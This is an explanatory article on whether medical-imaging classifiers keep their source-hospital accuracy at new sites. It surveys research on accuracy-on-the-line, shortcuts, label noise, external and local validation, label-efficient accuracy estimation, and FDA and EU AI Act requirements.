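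Stopping training early helped more, raising R² to 0.77 when Miller and colleagues ended each run at the point where it did best on held-out patches from the source. They don't know why it helped. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, also reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation.

The dataset may add to the scatter. The patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides, so a model that performs poorly on the stain in two or three of them can lose many points of accuracy. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing a varied set of images with many altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the scatter much more than doing it to the training set.

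Training on one slide from the new hospital raised accuracy on its other slides to 82.9%, so harder images don't fully explain the drop in accuracy there. Accuracy was still about ten points below the source score, possibly because the images are somewhat harder, one slide is too little to learn from, or the source score is too high, since its test patches come from slides used in training.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, from September 2026, reports a similar drop, from 96.6% at the source to 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals. The network's average prediction at the new hospitals was 0.34, although half of the patches contained tumour, so it probably missed tumours more often than it raised false alarms. The paper is about statistical inference and mentions these figures only in passing. They don't show whether models have improved since 2020, because both of the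 lower accuracies are within 1.5 standard deviations of the *WILDS* average of 70.3%. But they do show that a model's accuracy can differ by 11 points between two new hospitals, even though its source score is the same for both.

### When a higher source score goes with a lower one elsewhere

A model's source score is a poor guide to its score elsewhere when the two are weakly correlated, and misleading when they are negatively correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations on Camelyon17-WILDS by comparing models that earlier studies had left out.

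They started from ten networks that the *WILDS* team had trained with different random seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, which turns the features into an answer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the training data, with ten new seeds. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the procedure with a method that trains 24 last layers side by side and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

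total loss = classification loss + λ × similarity of the 24 classifiers.

The similarity term compares the classifiers' gradients, which show how much each classifier's score would change if a feature changed slightly. The term is high when two classifiers respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes them to use different features. Training with this penalty produced 24,000 more models with a much wider range of accuracies.

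Among the ordinary models built on the same network, longer training typically went with slightly higher accuracy at the source and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The more varied models made the pattern much clearer. In some plots, as accuracy at the source increased, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell. In those cases, a developer who always kept the version with the highest source accuracy would miss the one that was most accurate at the new hospital.

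Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they sampled too narrow a set of models. Researchers often train all their models for the same long period, and some keep only those with the best source score. Using different network designs may not add much variety either, because they tend to learn similar features. To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues plotted only their ordinary models after ten passes, with all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a nearly vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found earlier on this dataset.

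They distinguish five patterns, four of them from the study by Wenzel and colleagues:

| Accuracy elsewhere plotted against source accuracy | Explanation | What the source score can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | mild shift | rank the models |
| Vertical line | underspecification: models equally good at the source differ elsewhere | nothing to separate the models |
| Flat line at low accuracy | severe shift: no model's skill carries over | nothing, as all the models fail |
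| No clear trend | underspecification in a task where source scores vary too | rank the models poorly, if at all |
| Falling line | misspecification: training rewards features that mislead elsewhere | rank the models in the wrong order |

Teney and colleagues suggest that larger shifts make misleading features more common and that the patterns therefore roughly follow the size of the shift, but they call this ordering informal. They also prove for a simple linear model that adding a misleading feature can reduce error at the source while increasing it elsewhere, much as the protocol mark does in the two-cue example.

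The evidence from Camelyon17-WILDS is limited because source accuracy varied very little among the ordinary models, and the clearest trends came from models that a developer would not normally build. The training and source test patches also share slides, so longer training could raise the source score partly by fitting those slides more closely, which would not help on new slides from any hospital. A source test on new slides might therefore show a weaker negative trend.

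Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets using standard training methods and found negative correlations to some extent in four. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, in which the version with the best source score was often not the best on the shifted images. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common such cases are. Other methods, which use additional knowledge about the task, have surpassed both the highest source accuracy and the highest new-hospital accuracy from their Camelyon17 experiments, so a trade-off among one set of models isn't a fixed limit.

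### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn a positive correlation negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the MNIST digits in which the task is to tell low digits from high ones and the digit's colour partly predicts the label. They changed a share of the labels at random, trained networks until they fitted every training label, even the wrong ones, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour predicted the label less well. Networks that did better at the source also did better on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

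They found the same on satellite images, where the geographic region partly predicted the type of building or land. They trained more than 400 networks, some on clean labels and some on data where they had corrupted labels with a probability of 50%:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Correlation between source and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| clean | complete | positive |
| noisy | complete | negative |
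| noisy | incomplete, for example because training stopped early | positive but weaker |

To fit a wrong label on a training image, a network has to use irrelevant details of that image, because the relevant features point to the right label. After fitting many wrong labels, it has given a little weight to many such details. Suppose a classifier calls any image that scores above 0 a tumour, and a tumour image scores 1. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 400 irrelevant features. If scanner B shifts every one of these features by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, to −1, and the classifier misses the tumour. If the shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only about 0.1.

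Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that the shift affects only the irrelevant features and tends to push against the classifier's weights on them. They consider the second assumption mild because a shift is unlikely to be exactly neutral, but the example suggests that the size of the push matters a lot.

Wrong labels can also make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. If 10% of scanner A's labels are wrong, the predictions of a model that recognises every tumour match only 90% of them. A protocol mark that matches the recorded label in 95% of cases then predicts the label better than the tumour does.

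More training data from the same source does not necessarily improve accuracy elsewhere. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets always improved accuracy at the source, but when some labels were wrong, they reduced accuracy on the shifted data. By contrast, in experiments by Miller and colleagues, more data improved accuracy on both. Part of the explanation may be that a larger set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. With 2% of labels wrong, 4,000 training patients include 80 mislabelled ones, and 40,000 include 800.

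The satellite experiment used far more than 2% noise, and the digits showed a positive correlation when the noise was low, so we can't conclude that 2% is enough to reverse the ranking of tumour classifiers. Some medical labels are wrong much more often than that, though, such as those for joint disease in the upper-limb X-rays described earlier. A developer could reduce the risk by stopping training before the network fits every label. Early stopping kept the correlation positive in the satellite experiment and strengthened it in the tumour patches of Miller and colleagues. Teney and colleagues also found that accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall late in training. These three results may have different causes, but all are reasons to doubt models trained to fit their source as closely as possible.

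### When the mix of patients changes

The relation can also bend when the new source has the same kinds of patients in different proportions. For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In a typical setup, one group made up 90% of the training data and another 10%, while each made up half of the new test data. Accuracy on the small group followed a curve when plotted against accuracy on the large one. The curve was most pronounced in datasets with a shortcut, and bent more as the researchers strengthened the shortcut. Over part of the range, models that did better on the large group consistently did worse on the small one.

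Suppose that 90% of scanner A's patients belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one, and that scanner B sees equal numbers of both:

| Model | Common group | Rare group | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Second | 98% | 68% | 95% | 83% |

The second model gains one point on scanner A and loses three on scanner B. More generally, if a model gains a points on the common group and loses b points on the rare one, its accuracy rises on scanner A when b is less than 9a and falls on scanner B when b is greater than a. Any change with b between a and 9a therefore raises accuracy on scanner A and lowers it on scanner B. A developer who reports accuracy for each group separately would notice the loss on the rare group without any images from scanner B.

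### What a clean line leaves untested

Most of the nearly perfect lines come from benchmarks where the shift is mild or does not affect what the models have learned to rely on. The best examples are the repeated versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose makers tried to change nothing. If a shortcut worked at the source but failed on the new images, models that relied on it would fall below the line. When all the models lie on the line, either none uses such a shortcut or they all use it to an extent that rises with their source score. Either way, the benchmark can't show which model would perform better if a shortcut failed.

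This makes it risky to conclude that source accuracy is generally a good guide by looking only at benchmarks where source and target scores fall close to a line. A benchmark is most informative about shortcuts when models with equal source scores score differently on it. This happens on Camelyon17-WILDS, though the variation is partly due to the small number of slides.

Clean lines are still useful evidence about ordinary changes. The satellite images in the table come from later years than the training images, and the wildlife photographs come from cameras in new places. Users of such models face both kinds of change. Miller and colleagues also found that a set of models that follows a line for one shift often does so for similar shifts. If several classifiers kept their ranking when a hospital replaced a CT scanner, it would be reasonable to expect a similar result at the next replacement,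 unless the new scanner differs in some obvious way.

### Ranking models and predicting their accuracy

Even a nearly perfect line ranks similar models less reliably than its R² suggests. A high R² partly reflects the wide range of models in the plot, from very poor ones to very good ones, whereas a developer normally chooses among a few good ones. Suppose the models in a plot average 80% on scanner B, and about two thirds of them score between 52% and 95%. Suppose also that their deviations from the line are independent and normally distributed on the probit scale. For typical slopes, the chance that the better of two models on scanner A is also better on scanner B is then roughly as follows:

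| R² | 96% against 95% on scanner A | 95% against 90% on scanner A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79% | more than 99% |
| 0.77 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 53% | 59% |

When R² is 0.40, as it is for the tumour patches, choosing the model that scores one point higher at the source is hardly better than choosing at random. The actual chance of picking the model that scores higher elsewhere could be greater if the two models make similar mistakes, because they would then tend to deviate from the line in the same direction.

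The table also leaves out the sampling error in the source scores. Suppose one model gets 960 of the 1,000 test patients right and another gets 950, with the first right on 30 patients that the second gets wrong and wrong on 20 that the second gets right. The standard error of the difference is √50/1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. The one-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the first model may not be better even on scanner A.

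The source score is most useful for ruling out clearly inferior models. It works best when the developer trained all the candidates on the same data and in similar ways, and when the new source differs only mildly from the original. It can fail when one candidate relies on a shortcut, when the labels are poor or when the candidates were pretrained on different data. Sharma and Tapadiva tested blood-cell encoders that differed in this last way, and the one that ranked first at the source fell to tenth elsewhere.

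Predicting one model's accuracy takes more information than ranking several. To rank models, the developer only needs to know that the line slopes upwards. To predict an accuracy, they also need the slope and offset for that destination, which they can estimate by testing other models on labelled images there. Suppose the tumour classifier scores 95% on scanner A and 80% on scanner B, and an older version scores 90% and 70%. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.87 and an offset of −0.59, and it predicts about 88% on scanner B for a new version that scores 98% on scanner A. Results from two models aren't enough to tell how far others scatter around the line, so the developer would need to test several more before relying on that prediction. They would have to repeat this testing for a hospital with scanner C.

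Developers can also use the line to test claims of robustness. If a new training method produces a model with 92% on scanner A, the line predicts about 74% on scanner B. A result of 80% would suggest that the method helps on scanner B beyond what the scanner A score explains. But a model above the line is not necessarily better. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line. If the classifier with 95% on scanner A and 80% on scanner B guessed on one image in five, its scores would fall to 86% and 74%, but the 74% would be about ten points above the line's prediction for a model with 86% on scanner A.

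## How to find out whether the score holds at a new site

The most direct way to find out how accurate the tumour classifier is on scanner B is to test it on labelled images from scanner B. Some researchers want every model to pass an external validation, a test of the finished model on data from a source that played no part in its development. Others doubt that a good result at one outside hospital is strong evidence about the next, so they want each hospital to carry out a local validation on its own patients and keep repeating it.

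### How much models lose in external validation

External validation matters because models often do worse away from their source. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 papers from 2015 to 2019 that applied deep learning to medical scans. Only 169 included an external validation, and 77 allowed a direct comparison with performance at the source. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 papers (22%).

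The 77 comparisons use different measures, such as AUC, accuracy and the Dice score, so the 6% is only a rough guide to accuracy. If the 6% did apply to the tumour classifier, its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 89%, and the worst loss among the comparisons would leave it barely better than guessing. Kelly and colleagues also suspect publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish models that fail at a second hospital, the true average loss is larger.

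A newer review found little to work with. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies published between January 2022 and June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model both at its source and elsewhere. They screened 318 titles and abstracts, rejected 211 for lack of external validation, and ended up with six studies:

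| Task | At the source | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT: COVID-19, influenza or neither | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 87.9%, specificity 87.2% | AUC 0.90, sensitivity 83.4%, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI: cancer | AUC 0.95, sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | AUC 0.91, sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Whole-body CT: bone metastases | accuracy 92.3% | accuracy 91.1% |
| Brain MRI: multiple sclerosis lesions | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |
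| MRI of the nasopharynx: cancer | AUC 0.92, sensitivity 79.5%, specificity 91% | AUC 0.88, sensitivity 74.3%, specificity 92.8% |
| CT of the neck: fractures | sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but only four of the studies give an AUC for both tests. Suleman and colleagues describe external performance as consistently lower, although specificity rose in two of the studies. The largest change was in the neck fracture model, which they say was tested externally on an older group of patients. It detected fractures as well as before, but it gave false alarms for 30% of the people without a fracture, up from 6%. The 30% figure seems to come from only 50 people, so the true rate could be from about 18% to 45%.

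Adding artificially generated lesions to the training images also raised the multiple sclerosis model's AUC at other sites from 0.836 to 0.933.

Suleman and colleagues want external validation on varied groups of patients to be mandatory. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The average losses in these reviews are modest, but a hospital can't use an average to predict whether the model it buys will lose one point or forty at its own site.

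### Why a good external result may not transfer

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of external tests can settle whether a model's score will hold at a new site. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently (for example, with different scanners), and both patients and measurements change over time. A single external validation therefore shows only how the model performed in one place at one time.

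A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital had a pooled AUC of 0.77 when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval, the range to expect for the AUC at one further site, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Testing at 24 sites gave a fairly good estimate of the average AUC, but the model could still have performed poorly or well at a 25th hospital.

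A model can score lower at a new site without having got worse if the patients there are more alike, which makes them harder to rank. In an external validation of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation, at many sites. They also recommend that every hospital validate a model locally before using it. But they question some journals' rule that a paper presenting a new model must include an external validation. Such a rule may tempt researchers to report whichever outside dataset gave a good result.

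In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that developers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. They propose a local test before every deployment, repeated at intervals. A hospital can first run the model on past patients and then in silent mode, where the model processes new patients but staff don't see its answers. Once the diagnoses are known, the hospital compares them with the model's answers. Youssef and colleagues also suggest using these patients to fine-tune the model, in which case the hospital would need a fresh set of patients for the next test.

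Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, had already objected that requiring models to work everywhere can rule out models that would be useful at some sites. Their objection is most convincing for models whose inputs include a hospital's own routines, such as when doctors order a blood test. Nigam Shah, one of Youssef's co-authors, accepts in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that models based on biology alone should work the same for everyone. A tumour classifier is not based on biology alone, because its input is an image, which also depends on the scanner.

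Local testing can show that a model needs adjusting even after a large study, as happened recently in breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system, first on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence anyone's care. They found that the new data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating.

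### A hospital that will only ever use scanner A

If the developer drew the 1,000 test patients from the same hospital, the in-distribution test is already close to a local validation. A supporter of local validation could reasonably ignore a poor result on scanner B, because it would not lower the classifier's accuracy on scanner A.

A supporter of external validation could reply that the result shows what the classifier relies on. A model that uses only the protocol mark passes every local test on scanner A until the hospital changes how it uses the mark, whereas a test on scanner B would have exposed the problem years earlier.

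The hospital can also look for such cues in its own data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the patients on factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order. This check works only for cues that the hospital records.

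Test data can stop resembling a hospital's patients over time, even if nobody replaces the scanner. Researchers followed EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the rate the model predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, because patients and surgery had both changed. The model's AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

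A software update to scanner A could have a similar effect overnight. The classifier may also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that vendors regularly update approved mammography models. To watch for both, the hospital could check the classifier against the confirmed diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients every month and raise an alarm at ten or more errors. If accuracy is still 95%, a false alarm will occur in 2.8% of months, or about once every three years. If an update has lowered accuracy to 88%, the first monthly check has a 77% chance of catching it. A fall to 93% could go unnoticed for much longer.

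A change in the mix of patients may not be visible in the images. If the hospital adds a screening clinic, most positive results may become false alarms, even though the scanner and its software haven't changed.

### Checking 100 patients on scanner B

Suppose a hospital with scanner B collects 100 patients with confirmed diagnoses, runs the classifier on their images and finds 80 correct answers. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87%. This rules out the advertised 95%. If the true accuracy were 95%, the chance of 80 or fewer correct answers would be about one in ten million.

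A large drop in accuracy is easy to detect. Getting 24 of 30 cases right would have been enough to rule out 95%, because the interval would have been 61% to 92%. Smaller drops are much harder to detect. If the classifier had got 90 of the 100 right, the interval would have been 82% to 95.1%, and the hospital could not have ruled out 95%.

The hospital will also want to know what kinds of errors the classifier makes. Suppose half of the 100 patients had a tumour and the 20 errors were 14 missed tumours and six false alarms. The sensitivity is 72%, but with only 50 tumours its interval is 58% to 84%. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest category. That would require 200 to 400 patients if half have a tumour, and 10,000 to 20,000 in a screening programme where 1% do.

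How the hospital chooses patients matters as much as the number. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis often had images that looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the classifier may do better or worse on them than on everyone else. The safest approach is to choose patients at random and then establish the diagnosis for all of them, which for people who seem healthy may mean waiting a year or more to see whether a tumour appears.

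### Importance weighting

Several methods try to estimate accuracy on scanner B mainly from unlabelled images from that scanner, because labels are expensive and the images alone cost almost nothing.

Importance weighting reuses the labelled test set from scanner A but gives more weight to the images that would be common on scanner B. If the model's score on image xᵢ, written cᵢ, is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

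estimated accuracy on B = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, with w(x) = P_B(x) / P_A(x).

The weight w is how many times as often an image occurs on scanner B as on scanner A. To estimate it, a developer can train a second classifier to tell the two scanners apart, using equal numbers of images from each. If that classifier gives an image a probability q of coming from scanner B, the estimated weight is q/(1 − q).

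In the earlier example, the tumour classifier got 68 of 100 blurred images and 882 of 900 sharp ones right. If 30% of the images at the new site are blurred, each blurred image gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each sharp one a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The estimated accuracy at the new site is then (3 × 68 + 0.78 × 882)/1,000, or about 89%. This estimate needs no new labels.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that an image has the same chance of showing a tumour wherever it comes from, and that every kind of image from scanner B sometimes occurs on scanner A. A change of scanner can break both assumptions. If scanner B shows healthy tissue as bright as scanner A shows tumours, the method will give high weights to the wrong images. And if a network can tell the scanners apart almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues' network could with two hospitals, nearly all the images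 from scanner A get a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on a handful of unusual images. The method is better suited to a change in the mix of patients on one scanner than to a change of scanner.

### Agreement on the line

Another method uses several models and needs no labels from the new site. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) built on the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues by measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When the models' accuracies lay close to a line, their rates of agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset.

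To use this on scanner B, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on scanner A and measure their accuracy there.
2. For every pair of networks, calculate how often they agree on images from scanner A and on unlabelled images from scanner B.
3. Plot the second figure against the first on probit axes and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, put a network's accuracy on scanner A into the line's equation to predict its accuracy on scanner B.

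Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 97% of the images from scanner A and 85% of those from scanner B, and another pair agrees on 90% and 70%. After a probit transform of these percentages, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.85 and an offset of −0.57. For a network with 95% accuracy on scanner A, the line predicts about 80% accuracy on scanner B. A real application would use many more pairs.

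Baek and colleagues call this simple version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular networks whose accuracy is in question. For each pair it sets up the equation

average accuracy on B = agreement on B + slope × (average accuracy on A − agreement on A),

with every quantity converted to probits before averaging. The two accuracies on B are the unknowns. Three networks give three equations for three unknowns, and with more networks the developer looks for the accuracies that fit all the equations best.

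Baek and colleagues compared the predictions with the true accuracies. The table gives the average error in percentage points, along with that of ATC, a rival method based on how confident each model is in its answers:

| New images | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
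| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour patches (Camelyon17-WILDS) | 0.226 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method did worst on the tumour patches, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Its average error there was 5.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a fall of 20 points but too large to help much in deciding whether the classifier is 80% or 85% accurate. The developer can spot this problem without any labels by looking at how scattered the agreement points are. On the wildlife photographs, averaging each model's confidence worked better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.5 points.

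The warning can fail if all the networks use the same shortcut. Networks that rely only on the protocol mark would agree on nearly every image from either scanner, so the method would predict almost no loss even as their accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines differ for other kinds of model, such as random forests, and they don't claim that the pattern is universal.

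A hospital that has bought a single classifier has no other networks to compare it with, but the vendor could supply versions saved at different points during training. Baek and colleagues tried this with a single training run on each of two datasets, and the average errors were 2.2 points for a repeat of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points for ImageNet-V2.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample from the new site together with a large unlabelled one. It estimates an average, such as the share of patients with a tumour. With N unlabelled images, n labelled ones and a model's predictions f,

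estimate = average of f over the N unlabelled images + average of (Y − f) over the n labelled images.

The first term is the model's estimate, and the second corrects it by the model's average error. If both samples are random draws from the new site, the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, though a worse model makes it less precise.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* tested the method on the tumour patches described earlier, from two new hospitals, where the correction had to add about 0.16 to the network's average prediction. The network's errors varied so much from patch to patch that the plain method sometimes did worse than using the labels alone. PPI++, a version that gives the predictions less weight when they are less useful, reduced the mean squared error by 16% with 100 labels.

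The paper's method first uses the labelled patches to adapt the network to the new hospitals. It does this in rounds, so that a patch's label is never used to correct a network trained on that patch. With 100 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by 28%, so they were as useful as about 139 ordinary labels. The gain was larger with more labels. Across this dataset and one of satellite images, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 88% to 99% of trials, so some were a little too narrow.

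These experiments estimated how common tumours were, but the same formula can estimate accuracy if Y is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and f is the classifier's stated confidence. Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 100 labelled patients from scanner B right with an average confidence of 92%, and its average confidence on 5,000 unlabelled patients is 90%. The estimated accuracy is 90% + (80% − 92%) = 78%. This is below 80% because the classifier was more confident on the labelled patients than on the rest, which suggests the labelled patients were slightly easier.

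How much this helps depends on whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. If the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.5, PPI++ reduces the margin of error from 7.8 points to about 6.8, and if there is no correlation, it doesn't reduce it at all. It would help very little with overconfident classifiers whose errors are spread across all levels of confidence, like the blood-cell models tested on new laboratories' images. But a shortcut can't distort this estimate as it can with the other two methods, because the labelled patients from scanner B reveal the errors.

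A hospital with no labels could use agreement on the line as an early warning, if the vendor cooperates. To decide whether to use the classifier on patients, it should label at least 100 of its own cases.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The main US document on this subject is still a draft, the guidance on medical devices containing AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it recommends what developers should submit for approval and how they should design, deploy and maintain their devices. The FDA had earlier listed the final version in the second tier of its plans, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now made it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

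MedTech Dive describes a requirement that developers train their algorithms on data that reflect the device's intended population. For the tumour classifier, this would cover the patients' age and health more obviously than the make of the scanner, although a change of scanner can reduce accuracy as much as a change in patients.

The FDA has finished a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan sets out in advance how a manufacturer will modify an AI device and test the modified version. It might cover changing a threshold for a new type of scanner, an adjustment the mammography system needed.

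Once it applies, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers will have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy, and a developer could state 95% without a hospital learning how accurate the classifier is on the hospital's own scanner.

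Reporting standards apply to research papers, not products. Suleman and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on clinical prediction models, calls for transparent validation and external testing. Such a guideline helps readers see which hospitals and patients a score comes from, but it can't make up for tests that nobody ran. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that most breast screening studies still evaluate an algorithm at one site, on one device from one manufacturer.
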